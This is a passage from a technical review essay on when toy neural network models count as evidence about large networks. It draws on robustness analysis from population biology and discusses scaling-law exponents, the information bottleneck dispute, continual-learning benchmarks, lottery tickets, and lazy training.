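Researchers can also check the order of events inside the network. If the addition circuit had formed only after test accuracy rose, it could not have caused the rise. Following a network through training can reveal causes that researchers would miss if they only disabled heads in the finished model. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, so induction may help a model develop a mechanism that later replaces it.

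The most efficient experiments are those for which the rival mechanisms predict different results. For grokking, several of these are cheap:

| Observation in a network that groks | Explanation of the delay that it counts against |
|---|---|
| The weights grow as test accuracy rises | The weights have to shrink first |
| Internal features hardly change | Training passes from lazy to rich |
| Test loss rises before it falls | The linear student without weight decay |
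| The delay remains after removing updates along the weights | The network is mostly scaling up its scores |

The same approach would work for in-context learning. In the regression example above, one step of gradient descent predicts 3, while fitting the line exactly predicts 6. But if the inputs are perpendicular and of length 1, and the step size is 1, the two methods always make the same prediction, so such prompts can't show which one a Transformer uses, however many are tested.

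Pretraining the small language models of Muckatira and colleagues again with different output multipliers would help test whether lazy training causes the lag between familiar and unfamiliar phrases. If it does, a smaller multiplier should shorten the lag. If the familiar phrases are simply easier, the lag should largely remain.

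## When does agreement among many toy models count as evidence?

A plateau followed by a sudden drop appears in the two-weight network, in a simplified attention layer and in many other toy models. These models may agree because they share a mechanism with large networks, or because they share a simplification with each other, so each new example is not necessarily further evidence that large networks learn the same way. Ecologists and economists also work with models they know to be false, and scientists and philosophers have argued for sixty years about how much evidence agreement among such models provides.

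### Independent lies

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) suggested studying one problem with several models that make different simplifications but share a biological assumption. If the models give similar results, those results probably don't depend on the simplifications. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Philosophers call this method robustness analysis.

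Levins used agreement among three models to argue that species in an unpredictable environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. One model had two distinct habitats, another had a continuous range of environments, and the third followed two variants of a single gene.

He also described a case in which agreement was misleading. A standard equation for a population of size x, with growth rate r and an upper limit K set by the environment, is

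dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

Theorists had used the logistic equation to derive the claim that species with a high r have smaller populations on average. A model of many predators and prey, with no limit K, gave the same result. But in both models a high r also makes an oversized population crash faster, which nobody had meant r to represent. The result can also reverse if outside predators remove animals at a rate p, because the population then settles at K(1 − p/r). With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, the population settles at 500 when r is 0.2 and at 800 when r is 0.5. Levins concluded that the claim was too fragile to assert as a biological fact, even though two quite different models supported it.

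### From agreement to a conditional claim

In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that comparing models is not observation. Agreement among models guarantees that their shared conclusion is true only if we know that at least one of them is true. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) quotes Orzack and Sober's warning that there may be "something common among the frameworks" that has nothing to do with the world.

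Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, accepts that agreement among models isn't enough on its own and sets out four steps to make it stronger evidence. His example is the predator-prey model that Volterra used to explain changes in Adriatic fish populations.

1. **Find the common result.** In Volterra's model, the ratio of average predators to average prey is rb/m. If the prey also have an upper limit K, it is r(b/m − 1/(aK)). Fishing lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls in both models. The endless cycles of the original model are not robust, because they disappear once K is added.
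2. **Find the common structure.** In all the models that give this result, the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey.
3. **Interpret it.** Theorists then have to say which features of real populations the mathematics describes.
4. **Test how far it holds.** They vary the models further to find out what breaks the link between structure and result.

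Comparing the models yields a conditional claim that, other things being equal, a system with this structure will show this result. Weisberg says that our confidence in this claim comes from the past success of such equations in describing populations, not from the agreement itself. To apply the claim to a particular sea, someone still has to show that the sea has this structure and that nothing else overrides its effect.

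Neural network theorists can be more confident in such a claim than ecologists can, because they know the equations of training. But like ecologists, they still have to find the structure in the network they are modeling.

### What independence is worth

Suppose a toy model shows a result with probability 0.9 if the result reflects a real mechanism of learning, and 0.3 if it doesn't. One toy that shows the result multiplies the odds in favour of the mechanism by 0.9/0.3 = 3. Three independent toys raise even odds to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, a probability of about 96 percent. If the three share the assumption that decides the outcome, the second and third were bound to agree with the first, so the odds stay at 3 to 1, or 75 percent.

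In practice, nobody is sure whether the toy models are independent. The last column of the table assumes a 10 percent chance that they all share the decisive assumption.

| Toys that all agree | Independent | Decisive assumption shared | 10% chance that it is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 3 to 1 | 7 to 1 |

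A small doubt about whether toy models are independent halves the value of three as evidence and removes nearly all the value of twenty. The odds in the last column eventually fall because independent toy models would sometimes miss even a real mechanism, so twenty successes out of twenty suggest that the models have something else in common.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when researchers keep only the models that agree. Weisberg and a colleague later found Volterra's result in simulations of individual animals, which seem very different from his equations. But Houkes and Vaesen have pointed out that modellers reject such simulations if they fail to reproduce the result, so the agreement partly reflects which simulations they accept. The same can happen with toy networks. If a researcher tries five setups and publishes one that works, the chance that at least one works is 83 percent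 even without a real mechanism, and the published toy multiplies the odds that the mechanism is real by only 1.2.

McLoone, Orzack and Sober raised a more basic objection in 2025. If a model's assumptions imply a result, that implication is a logical truth. A perfect reasoner would already know it, so it can't be new evidence. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, replies that real modellers don't know everything their assumptions imply, so they learn something when a result still follows without an assumption they thought it needed. He agrees that this alone is not empirical confirmation.

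The objection is weaker when researchers train a toy network and record what happens, because the result is an observation, though only of a small network. The odds in the table also apply only to what causes the result in the toy networks.

### Which assumptions can we replace?

*Robustness analysis disclaimer* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2012) defends robustness analysis in economics by distinguishing substantial assumptions from tractability assumptions. Substantial assumptions describe the mechanism of interest and should be reasonably realistic. Tractability assumptions make the mathematics solvable. For example, in one economic model, industry clusters in one place if economies of scale are large, firms have strong market power and transport is cheap. Some versions assume that transport costs rise linearly with distance, and others that part of the cargo "melts" on the way,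 like an iceberg. Both assumptions are false, but in different ways. Since industry clusters under either, economists can be more confident that the result comes from cheap transport and not from the formula for its cost.

In *Buyer beware*, Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011) argue that robustness analysis is a way to discover hypotheses, not to confirm them, because some false assumptions always remain and the result may depend on one of them. They also doubt that models built with the same tools are ever independent enough. Kuorikoski and colleagues answer that no model could pass a test that requires every assumption to be true, and that confidence grows gradually as different people try to overturn a result. They partly share the worry about common tools, and say that robustness analysis cannot help a field that never questions its core assumptions.

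That worry seems the more serious one for toy networks, because theorists often choose the same conditions to make their models solvable. Four common choices are Gaussian inputs (random numbers from a bell curve), small starting weights, squared error as the loss and training in continuous time. We can replace each in the two-weight network and see whether the plateau remains.

| Shared assumption | Replacement | Effect on the plateau |
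|---|---|---|
| Gaussian inputs | Any inputs with the same average square | None |
| Squared error | Another loss that pushes the slope upwards from zero | It remains, but the end of the curve changes |
| Continuous time | Small separate steps | Almost none |
| Both weights start small | One weight starts at 1 | It disappears |

The second row follows because, for equal weights and any smooth loss L, the learned slope u obeys du/dt = −2u L′(u). While u is small, its growth is proportional to u, whatever the loss. So, at least in this network, three of the assumptions are mostly for convenience, but small starting weights are essential. Agreement among a hundred toy models that all start with small weights doesn't show whether networks with larger starting weights have plateaus.

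### Strong components first

Learning in stages, with strong components first, is a good candidate for a robust result. Simon and colleagues describe it as a consistent finding across many analyses of deep linear networks. Greater depth, smaller starting weights, noisier training steps and weight decay all strengthen the tendency. Nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

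Self-supervised learning provides a less similar case. Here the network has no right answers to copy. It may learn, for example, to give matching outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph. *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) found that such training proceeds in separate steps, both in a solvable model and in deep image networks. In the smallest version, a single weight w processes both copies, and the loss is

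(1 − γw²)²

where γ measures how much the copies have in common. Gradient descent gives dw/dt = 4γw(1 − γw²), so a small w grows in proportion to itself, and faster if γ is larger. This network has only one layer, but both copies pass through the same weight, so the weight plays the part that a second layer plays in the two-weight network.

That suggests a common structure. In each case the loss depends on a product of adjustable quantities that all start small, and the size of one sets how fast another can change. The claim is that if a network has this structure, it learns in stages, beginning with the components that the training data push hardest.

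Weisberg's fourth step shows that "strong" needs a careful definition. In the network with two pairs of weights, the pair with a target slope of 3 was learned before the pair with a slope of 1. If we shrink the first pair's inputs until their average square is 0.1, that pair gets halfway at time 13.3, while the other still gets there at 3.45, so the order reverses. The order depends on the slope multiplied by the average square of the input, which measures how strongly input and output vary together.

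The order of learning can also arise without the common structure. A network with a single weight per input has no feedback between layers, yet it learns fastest from the inputs that vary most. Kernel regression also learns some components of a task much faster than others. Under one of Lehtinen's rules, deriving a result without some ingredient should lower our confidence that the ingredient is necessary, so the order alone is weak evidence of feedback between layers. A plateau before each step is better evidence, because neither the single-weight network nor kernel regression produces one.

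The conditional claim has good support, but applying it to language models has less. Wang and colleagues measured stepwise learning of individual tokens, which fits the claim but could also arise because some tokens depend on others. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to find the quantities that multiply each other in a language model and check whether they start small enough to cause the wait.

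### Many routes to a power law

Scaling laws offer a case in which agreement is worth much less. As a language model grows, its test loss falls roughly as

L(N) = E + A/N^α

where N is the number of parameters, E is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and A and α are constants. The exponent α sets how quickly growth pays off. Similar formulas describe the effect of more data and more computation.

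Theorists have derived power laws like this from very different toy models. Marcus Hutter's learner memorizes items, some of which are much more common than others. In their quantization model, Eric Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful. Suppose that in both models the k-th most common item or skill has a frequency proportional to k^(−1−a). If a model has room for only the first N skills, the rest contribute an amount of loss proportional to N^(−a). If data are the limit instead, and each skill has to appear a few times to be learned, D examples cover about D^(1/(1+a)) skills, and the loss falls as D^(−a/(1+a)).

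Yasaman Bahri, Alexander Maloney and their respective colleagues worked with kernels and with networks that have fixed, random features. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) explains that the exponent in these models depends on how quickly successive patterns weaken. Bahri and colleagues also used another approach, which starts from the number of dimensions d along which the data really vary. The gaps between N points spread over d dimensions shrink as N^(−1/d), so errors that depend on the gaps also follow a power law. Yizhou Liu and colleagues (2025) derived a power law from superposition, in which the interference between overlapping features shrinks as the network gets wider.

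The models based on items, skills and patterns all assume a power law in the data and a network that learns the largest parts first, so we shouldn't count them as independent evidence. The geometric and superposition accounts get their power laws in other ways. But the theorists all knew the result beforehand and wanted a model that produced it. Since every account predicts a power law, observing one doesn't favour any account over the others, however many derivations there are.

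### Can anyone predict the exponent?

Researchers have to test the points on which the accounts differ to tell them apart. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) tested whether the data must contain a power law for the loss to follow one. They trained Transformers to predict random walks on a network, in which a walker moves from point to point along randomly chosen links. The loss followed a power law even when the correlations in the data did not. This refutes the claim that all scaling laws come from power laws in the data, although the scaling laws of language models still might.

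Barkeshli and colleagues also trained models on increasingly simple imitations of natural language, produced by language models with four, two and one layers and finally by a table of word pairs. The exponents changed steadily in one direction as the text became simpler. This is evidence against *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), which proposes that exponents are fixed and that changing the data or the architecture alters only constants such as A. The paper derives an exponent of one third for model size, which follows if one part of the loss falls as 1/width and another as 1/depth. The best design then keeps width and depth in proportion, and since the number of parameters, N, grows as width squared times depth, the loss falls as N^(−1/3). A defender of fixed exponents could reply that very simple text belongs to a different universality class, but the hypothesis is hard to refute unless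 they say in advance where one class ends and the next begins.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to predict an exponent in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens in a text fades with the distance between them, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more context. From these two measurements, their formula predicts the exponent for how performance improves with more data, with no free parameters.

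Two such measurements could be enough. Suppose correlations fade as n^(−β) at distance n, and P tokens of training data let a model detect correlations larger than about 1/√P. The model can then use context up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). If the further reduction in loss available from context beyond distance n shrinks as n^(−γ), then the reduction still available after training on P tokens shrinks as P^(−γ/(2β)).

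Cagnetta and colleagues report a close match for models in the style of GPT-2 and LLaMA, trained on short children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. This is much better evidence than another derivation of a power law, because the measured number could easily have differed from the predicted one. The result covers only cases where data are the limit, and only two collections of text. Simon and colleagues cite it as recent progress, but say that no theory can yet reliably predict exponents from the data and architecture across realistic settings.

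The exponents are also uncertain. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.076 for model size, using a formula without the constant E. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues included the constant and got 0.34. That choice can account for much of the gap. With unlimited data, Hoffmann's formula gives a loss of 2.46 for a model with 100 million parameters and 2.04 for one with a billion. A pure power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.08. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that even the power-law form may be an artifact of fits that allow too few alternatives. A theory that predicts an exponent of one third therefore agrees well with Hoffmann's fit and badly with Kaplan's, though both describe similar language models.

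## How can a simplified setup create the effect it seems to reveal?

The measured exponent of a scaling law depends partly on which formula researchers fit to the loss. In some experiments, a choice like this produces the whole effect. An effect is an artifact if it depends on a choice in the toy setup or the measurement that doesn't apply to the large network.

To call an effect in a toy model an artifact, we need to know something about the large network as well as the toy. Showing that the effect depends on a choice in the setup is not enough, because every experimental result depends on something. A seedling in a laboratory grows only if someone leaves the lamp on, but its growth isn't an artifact of the lamp, because plants outdoors get light too.

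### Starting weights and the plateau

The two-weight network has a plateau only if both weights start small. With a target slope of 1 and a starting product of 0.001, the learned slope reaches 90 percent of its target at time 4.55. If the product starts at 0.5, the slope grows fastest at the beginning and reaches 90 percent at time 1.10, without a plateau. The plateau is therefore an artifact of the setup if large networks don't start with similarly small weights.

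Large networks can learn quickly even though their individual weights usually start small. Engineers commonly make the starting weights smaller in wider networks, so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. Take a network with 10,000 pairs of weights, whose products add up to the learned slope, and let each weight start at random with a typical size of 0.01. The network closes the gap to its target at a rate equal to the sum of its squared weights, which is initially 20,000 × 0.0001 = 2. In the two-weight network whose slope starts at 0.001, each weight starts at about 0.03 and the initial rate is 0.002. The wide network gets halfway to its target at about time 0.33, compared with 3.45 for the two-weight network.

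The two-weight network probably exaggerates how often small starting weights cause plateaus in wide networks. A large network can still have a plateau if something else starts small. For example, an attention head that spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens gives each token a thousandth of it. That share is small because the text is long, and real language models do read long texts. To tell which explanation applies, researchers would have to measure how fast the network can learn the relevant component at the start, and whether that rate grows before the loss drops.

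### Do networks compress what they know about their input?

A well-known dispute over an artifact in deep learning concerns mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) tracked each layer's mutual information with the input and with the correct answer during training.

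Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network sorted patterns of 12 binary inputs into two classes, using layers that narrowed from 12 units to 2. All 4,096 possible patterns were equally likely. The hidden units used the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and flattens out at both ends. To calculate the information, the researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's activity fell into.

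Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby repeated the experiment with 50 random starts. For the first few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the right answer. Over the next thousands of epochs, they slowly lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that networks first fit their data and then compress it. They attributed the compression to the randomness of training on small batches, and proposed that it helps explain why deep networks do well on new data.

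In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the result with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU, which is much more common in practice and flattens out only on the negative side. The ReLU layers gained information about the input throughout training. Larger networks trained on MNIST showed the same contrast, with a different method of estimating information.

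To explain the difference, Saxe and colleagues used a model with a single hidden unit. It multiplies a random input from a bell curve by a weight w and applies tanh or ReLU. The table gives the measured information for several weights. The ReLU bins must extend to the largest activity that occurs in training, assumed here to be 400.

| Weight w | tanh, 30 bins from −1 to 1 | ReLU, 100 bins from 0 to 400 |
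|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.64 bits | 0.00 bits |
| 1 | 4.88 bits | 0.00 bits |
| 10 | 2.04 bits | 1.67 bits |
| 100 | 1.15 bits | 3.74 bits |

With a small weight, the tanh activities fall into a few bins near zero. At w = 1, they spread over all 30 bins. With a large weight, nearly all of them are close to −1 or 1, so the measurement shows little more than whether the input was positive. Weights tend to grow during training, so the measured information first rises and then falls.

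The apparent loss of information comes from rounding the tanh unit's activities into bins, which the network itself never does. Different inputs still produce slightly different activities, so the exact activity would identify the input at any weight. For a continuous input, the true mutual information is infinite throughout. In the original network, it would stay at 12 bits, enough to identify one of 4,096 patterns, as long as no two patterns produced exactly the same activity.

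Saxe and colleagues tested the other claims separately. Tanh networks compressed just as much when every training step used all the data, so random batches weren't the cause. A tanh network trained on 30 percent of the patterns compressed and still overfitted, while some linear networks did well on new data without compressing. They found a kind of compression in a linear network with 30 useful inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. The network lost information about the irrelevant inputs while it was learning from the useful ones, not in a separate later phase, and its total information about the input didn't fall.

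### The reply and the later evidence

Shwartz-Ziv (2022), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that the ReLU experiment also had a measurement problem. Saxe and colleagues chose one set of bins to cover the largest activity in any layer at any time. Bins that suit the end of training can be far too wide for the beginning, as the last column of the table shows.

In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) adjusted the measurement as the units' activities changed and found compression in some networks whose units' output doesn't level off at both ends. The compression didn't always occur, and it depended on the random starting weights. These results are therefore better evidence that ReLU networks can compress than that learning generally has two phases.

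In *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, Geiger (2020) reviewed 20 studies and found that different ways of estimating information often measured different things. Much of the reported compression was geometric, meaning that activities shrank or clustered. Clustering can be a real change in the network, since inputs of the same class may come to produce similar activity, but it doesn't mean the network has discarded information. Geiger also found the evidence that compression causes good generalization less convincing than the evidence against it.

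Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, avoided arbitrary bins by studying networks with 8-bit activities. Because these activities can take only a limited number of values, they could calculate the information exactly. They found compression in the last hidden layer with tanh, and in the output layer with both tanh and ReLU. Some compression is therefore real in networks that round their own activities. They had hoped to settle the dispute, but concluded that the answer depends on the architecture.

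*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) describes 375 trained networks with hidden units that output only 0 or 1. Nothnagel and Geiger first tested their estimator on random bits, where they knew the right answer. With 1,000 samples, its estimates began to fall short at around seven or eight bits and levelled off near ten, regardless of the true number. They calculated that 10,000 test images are enough for layers of up to about ten units, and concentrated on layers of that size.

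In a large majority of Nothnagel and Geiger's experiments, the information about the input ended at least 25 percent below its peak. But more compressed networks weren't consistently more accurate. The rank correlation between information and accuracy ranged from −0.76 for one design on MNIST to 0.86 for another on pictures of clothing. A negative value means that more compressed networks tended to be more accurate. They point out that a layer can lose information by discarding irrelevant details or by failing to learn useful ones.

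The apparent compression in the original tanh network was largely an artifact, but compression does occur in some networks. The claim that compression generally explains good performance has not held up. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a new measure, based on what inputs predict together beyond what they predict separately, and reports clear compression where the standard measure shows none. This result would be more persuasive if the measure also predicted which networks generalize, since researchers can usually find some quantity that falls during training.

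Later papers can also misstate details of the toy setup. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), which applies the compression idea to language models, says the 2017 networks were trained on MNIST, but they were trained on the 4,096 artificial patterns.

### Scrambled digits and forgetting

A test task can also create an effect by removing the main difficulty. In continual learning, a network learns a series of tasks without going back to the data from earlier ones, and tends to forget what it learned before. One family of methods tries to prevent this by adding a penalty to the loss on the new task:

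(c/2) × (F₁(w₁ − w₁*)² + F₂(w₂ − w₂*)² + …)

Here w₁* is the value of the first weight after the earlier tasks, F₁ estimates how much those tasks depend on that weight, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes weights that are important to the earlier tasks harder to change.

Researchers often tested such methods on permuted MNIST. The first task is to recognize ordinary handwritten digits. Each later task rearranges the pixels, in the same way for every image in that task. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this test in 2013 for a different purpose, to see whether networks form high-level concepts that they can reconnect to rearranged pixels.

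Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, call permuted MNIST an "unrealistic best case" for continual learning. Digits with newly shuffled pixels look unlike anything the network saw in earlier tasks, so it is uncertain about them. In practice, new situations often resemble old ones, and a network makes confident mistakes. For example, a Mars rover may encounter a new kind of soil, but its sensors will not be randomly rewired, the equivalent of shuffling pixels.

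This may matter because the usual classification loss pushes down the score of each wrong answer in proportion to the probability the network gives it. If a network shown a new 7 gives equal probability to all ten digits, training pushes down the score for "1" with a strength of 0.1. If the network is 99 percent sure that the 7 is a 1, the strength is 0.99, which is more likely to damage what it had learned about real 1s.

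Farquhar and Gal compared methods on another series of tasks, split MNIST, in which a network learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on. In the common version, the network is told which pair an image comes from and only has to choose between two digits. All the methods did well. When the network had to choose among all ten digits, two penalty methods completely forgot the earlier pairs. They classified only the latest pair correctly, so their accuracy across the five tasks was about 20 percent. A method that trained on generated imitations of old data remained nearly perfect.

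Farquhar and Gal developed that successful method themselves, but the penalty methods fail regardless of it. They also found that using more realistic images, with pictures of clothing in place of digits, did not expose the failure if the task still gave the network the pair of classes to choose from.

The lack of resemblance between shuffled tasks makes a method for preventing forgetting look better than it is, but it can be useful for studying other questions. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes experiments designed so that learning one task would not help with the next. The researchers shuffled the labels as well as the pixels to reduce any such help further.

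### Lottery tickets in larger networks

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis in 2018. Under this hypothesis, a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller one that, trained alone from the same starting weights, can match the large network's accuracy in no more steps. To find these "winning tickets", they trained the network, removed the smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and repeated. Removing a fifth of the remaining weights each time leaves about 11 percent after ten rounds.

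The method worked in small image networks. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle and colleagues report that it failed under standard training in two larger ones, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, but worked with warmup, in which the learning rate starts low and then rises. They also had more success when they reset the weights to their values from shortly after training began, which they called rewinding. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) describes how rewinding allowed such subnetworks to be found in much larger settings.

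The method works with rewinding, but this shows only that a network contains a trainable subnetwork after a little training. The claim that the random starting weights already contain one is stronger. The failure without rewinding doesn't refute that stronger claim, because a suitable subnetwork might exist that the method can't find.

Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, found that large networks could also be reset to their original starting weights if training was stable, so size alone was not the problem. Researchers test for this stability by training two copies from the same weights, with the data in different orders, and then averaging their final weights in various proportions. Training is stable if the averages perform about as well as the two copies. Small networks seem to have had this stability under ordinary settings, while the larger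 ones needed help to achieve it.

Maene and colleagues also found that the subnetworks tend to return to the same region of solutions as the full network. They argue that researchers couldn't have found these subnetworks without first training the full network, which makes them less useful for saving computation. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reported a different search method that finds subnetworks near the start of training, with accuracy comparable to or better than rewinding. Part of the original difficulty therefore came from the search method.

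### Where artifacts come from

These cases involve different kinds of choices, and each calls for a different check.

| Source | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Shuffled pixels make new tasks look unlike old ones | Restore the missing structure and repeat the experiment |
| Architecture | Tanh units flatten out at both ends | Use the kind of unit that the target uses |
| Optimizer | Warmup decides whether the search finds a ticket | Vary the learning rate, its schedule and the batch size |
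| Scale | Small networks can be reset to their starting weights | Try several sizes, and test what else changes with size |
| Numerical precision | Rounding errors can stop a network from grokking | Repeat the calculation with more digits |
| Metric | Coarse bins make information seem to disappear | Vary the bins, and measure something with a known answer |

Data can create artifacts in large models too, since fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can leave traces that ordinary training would not.

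When an effect depends on two choices together, changing only one can make it look like the sole cause. In the tanh network, the measured information fell because of both the activation function and the bins. Geiger notes that with small enough bins, many deep layers stay at the maximum value throughout training. Changing only the bins would suggest that the metric caused the fall, and changing only the activation function would suggest that the architecture did. Testing the combinations would show that both matter.

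A check can also change more than the researcher intended. Replacing tanh with ReLU forced Saxe and colleagues to choose new bins, and making a network larger can make its training less stable. It therefore makes sense to check the metric first. Researchers who have saved a network's activations can recalculate the information with different bins in minutes, without retraining the network.

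## How can experiments connect a toy setting to a realistic one?

To check whether an effect is an artifact of a toy setup, researchers usually change one choice in the setup and see whether the effect survives. In a bridging experiment, they change a toy setting step by step toward a realistic one, or the reverse, and record where the behaviour changes.

Suppose a toy network has a plateau and a large network doesn't, and a researcher designs a series of settings that runs from one to the other. Somewhere in the series, a setting with a plateau must sit next to one without, and the difference between those two settings accounts for the change. To find such a pair among 1,000 settings, the researcher can train the middle one, keep a half whose ends differ, and repeat, for at most ten rounds. If the plateau comes and goes several times, this method finds only one of the changes. A plateau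 at both ends of the series doesn't prove that the cause is the same, because the plateau could disappear halfway and return with a different cause.

Liu proposes interpolation between toy and real networks to answer the objection that the two may do the same thing for different reasons. He says researchers can start from either end, making the toy more complex or the real system simpler, but should change one feature at a time and avoid large jumps.

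Liu illustrates the method with a project he supervised. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages, showed a curious effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A student found the same effect in a simple network trained on points in a plane, but couldn't tell whether the mechanism was the same, and the quantity measured in the toy didn't transfer to the real model. Liu suggested keeping a realistic network and cutting the data to one typical image per class. If that network behaves like the toy, the difference between the toy and the original model must come from the original's richer data. If it behaves like the original, the difference comes from the network, or from using images instead of points. Liu doesn't report the result.

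### Turning one knob

The simplest way to connect a toy setting to a realistic one is to vary a single number. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) multiplied a network's output by a number α and divided the loss by α² to keep training speed comparable. They also subtracted the network's starting output, so that every version's output began at zero.

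A network with two weights illustrates the effect of α. If both weights start at 1, the output is α(w₁w₂ − 1)x, and the target slope is 1, then the product w₁w₂ has to reach 1 + 1/α. Each weight grows by 41 percent with α = 1, by 4.9 percent with α = 10, and by 0.5 percent with α = 100. K, the rate at which the remaining gap closes, doubles during training with α = 1 but rises by 1 percent with α = 100. Increasing α therefore moves the same network from rich to lazy training.

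Chizat and colleagues then raised α from 1 to 10 million, in factors of ten, in VGG-11, a widely used image network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped and then levelled off. In a second experiment, they widened two networks and compared ordinary training with training at α = 10 million. At that α, the hidden units switched on for the same inputs before and after training.

| Network | Ordinary training, test accuracy | Lazy training, test accuracy | Lazy training, training accuracy |
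|---|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| Wide ResNet | 91.0% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

Chizat and colleagues concluded that lazy training probably doesn't explain the success of networks like these. That seems right, but freezing the features may account for only a small part of the drop in accuracy, since other methods with fixed features had reached 82.3 and 84.2 percent on the same test. As the last column shows, the lazy networks couldn't fit their training images, while the ordinary ones got more than 99 percent of them right. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, which means that gradient descent learns some parts of the task extremely slowly. Turning up α therefore froze the features and also made training much harder to finish.

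It can also be hard to tell whether a step is small. In a plain ReLU network with q layers and no biases, multiplying every starting weight by λ is equivalent to multiplying α by λ^q. With eleven layers, doubling the starting weights is therefore equivalent to raising α from 1 to 2,048.

### Simplifying real data by degrees

Liu describes another student who built a simple dataset, found that the network behaved differently on it than on the real data, and failed to make it complex enough to match. The solution was to simplify the real data instead, using a parameter that could be adjusted.

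Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) simplified CIFAR-10 in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*. They started from a toy model, a single artificial neuron that learns to tell apart points from two rectangles. Their equations show that the neuron first uses only the average position of each class, then the covariances, which record how pairs of coordinates vary together, and only later statistics that involve more coordinates at once. The equations don't extend even to two-layer networks, but the same idea suggests an experiment on large ones. If a large network uses only averages and covariances early in training, it should learn just as well at that stage from fake images that match the real ones only in those statistics.

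Refinetti and colleagues trained an image network, ResNet18, on three copies of CIFAR-10, starting from the same weights each time. They made the first two copies and took the third from other researchers. They tested each version of the network on real photographs.

| Training images | What they share with CIFAR-10 | Steps for which accuracy matched |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from a bell curve for each class | Averages and covariances | About 50 |
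| Output of ten small image generators, one per class | The same, plus some higher-order statistics | About 1,000 |
| Output of a diffusion model | More realistic still | About 2,000 |

Each step uses 128 images, so training on the crudest copy worked as well as training on real photographs for the first 6,400 images. The order was the same in four other network designs, including a vision Transformer. It was also the same in a ResNet18 pretrained on a much larger collection of photographs, which matters because small, unrelated starting weights could have favoured simple statistics on their own.

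The steps on this path are uneven. A bell curve has no structure beyond its averages and covariances, but no distribution can have third-order structure without also having higher-order structure. Refinetti and colleagues therefore had to use image generators for the later copies, and couldn't control exactly what each one added. It also isn't clear which copy is closer to reality. A simple two-layer network eventually did better on real photographs after training on the bell-curve images than after training on the generators' images, while a small convolutional network did worse.

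Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design. They trained networks on real data and altered the test images, which gives more direct evidence about what ordinary training produces. In one test, they edited photographs of one class, such as planes, so that their averages and covariances matched those of another, such as birds. After about 1,000 steps, one type of network assigned more than 40 percent of the edited images to the new class, when guessing would give 10 percent. Later in training, the networks became less sensitive to such edits. Network size made little difference.

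Model size mattered more for text than for images. Belrose and colleagues tested the Pythia language models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on gibberish that matched real text only in how often each token occurs, or in how often each token follows another. The loss on this text fell until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,000, much as the image results would suggest. It then fell again, but in the smaller models it eventually went back up. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss late in training was lower towards the end of each passage, which suggests that the model was inferring the statistics of the gibberish from earlier tokens. Experiments on images alone, or on only the first thousand training steps, would have missed this difference between small and large models.

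### Reproducing a large-scale failure in a small model

Sometimes researchers first see an effect in a large system and then look for a small one that shows it too. Teams training large Transformers have reported runs that became unstable with settings that had worked at smaller sizes. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for the same failures in models small enough to train many times.

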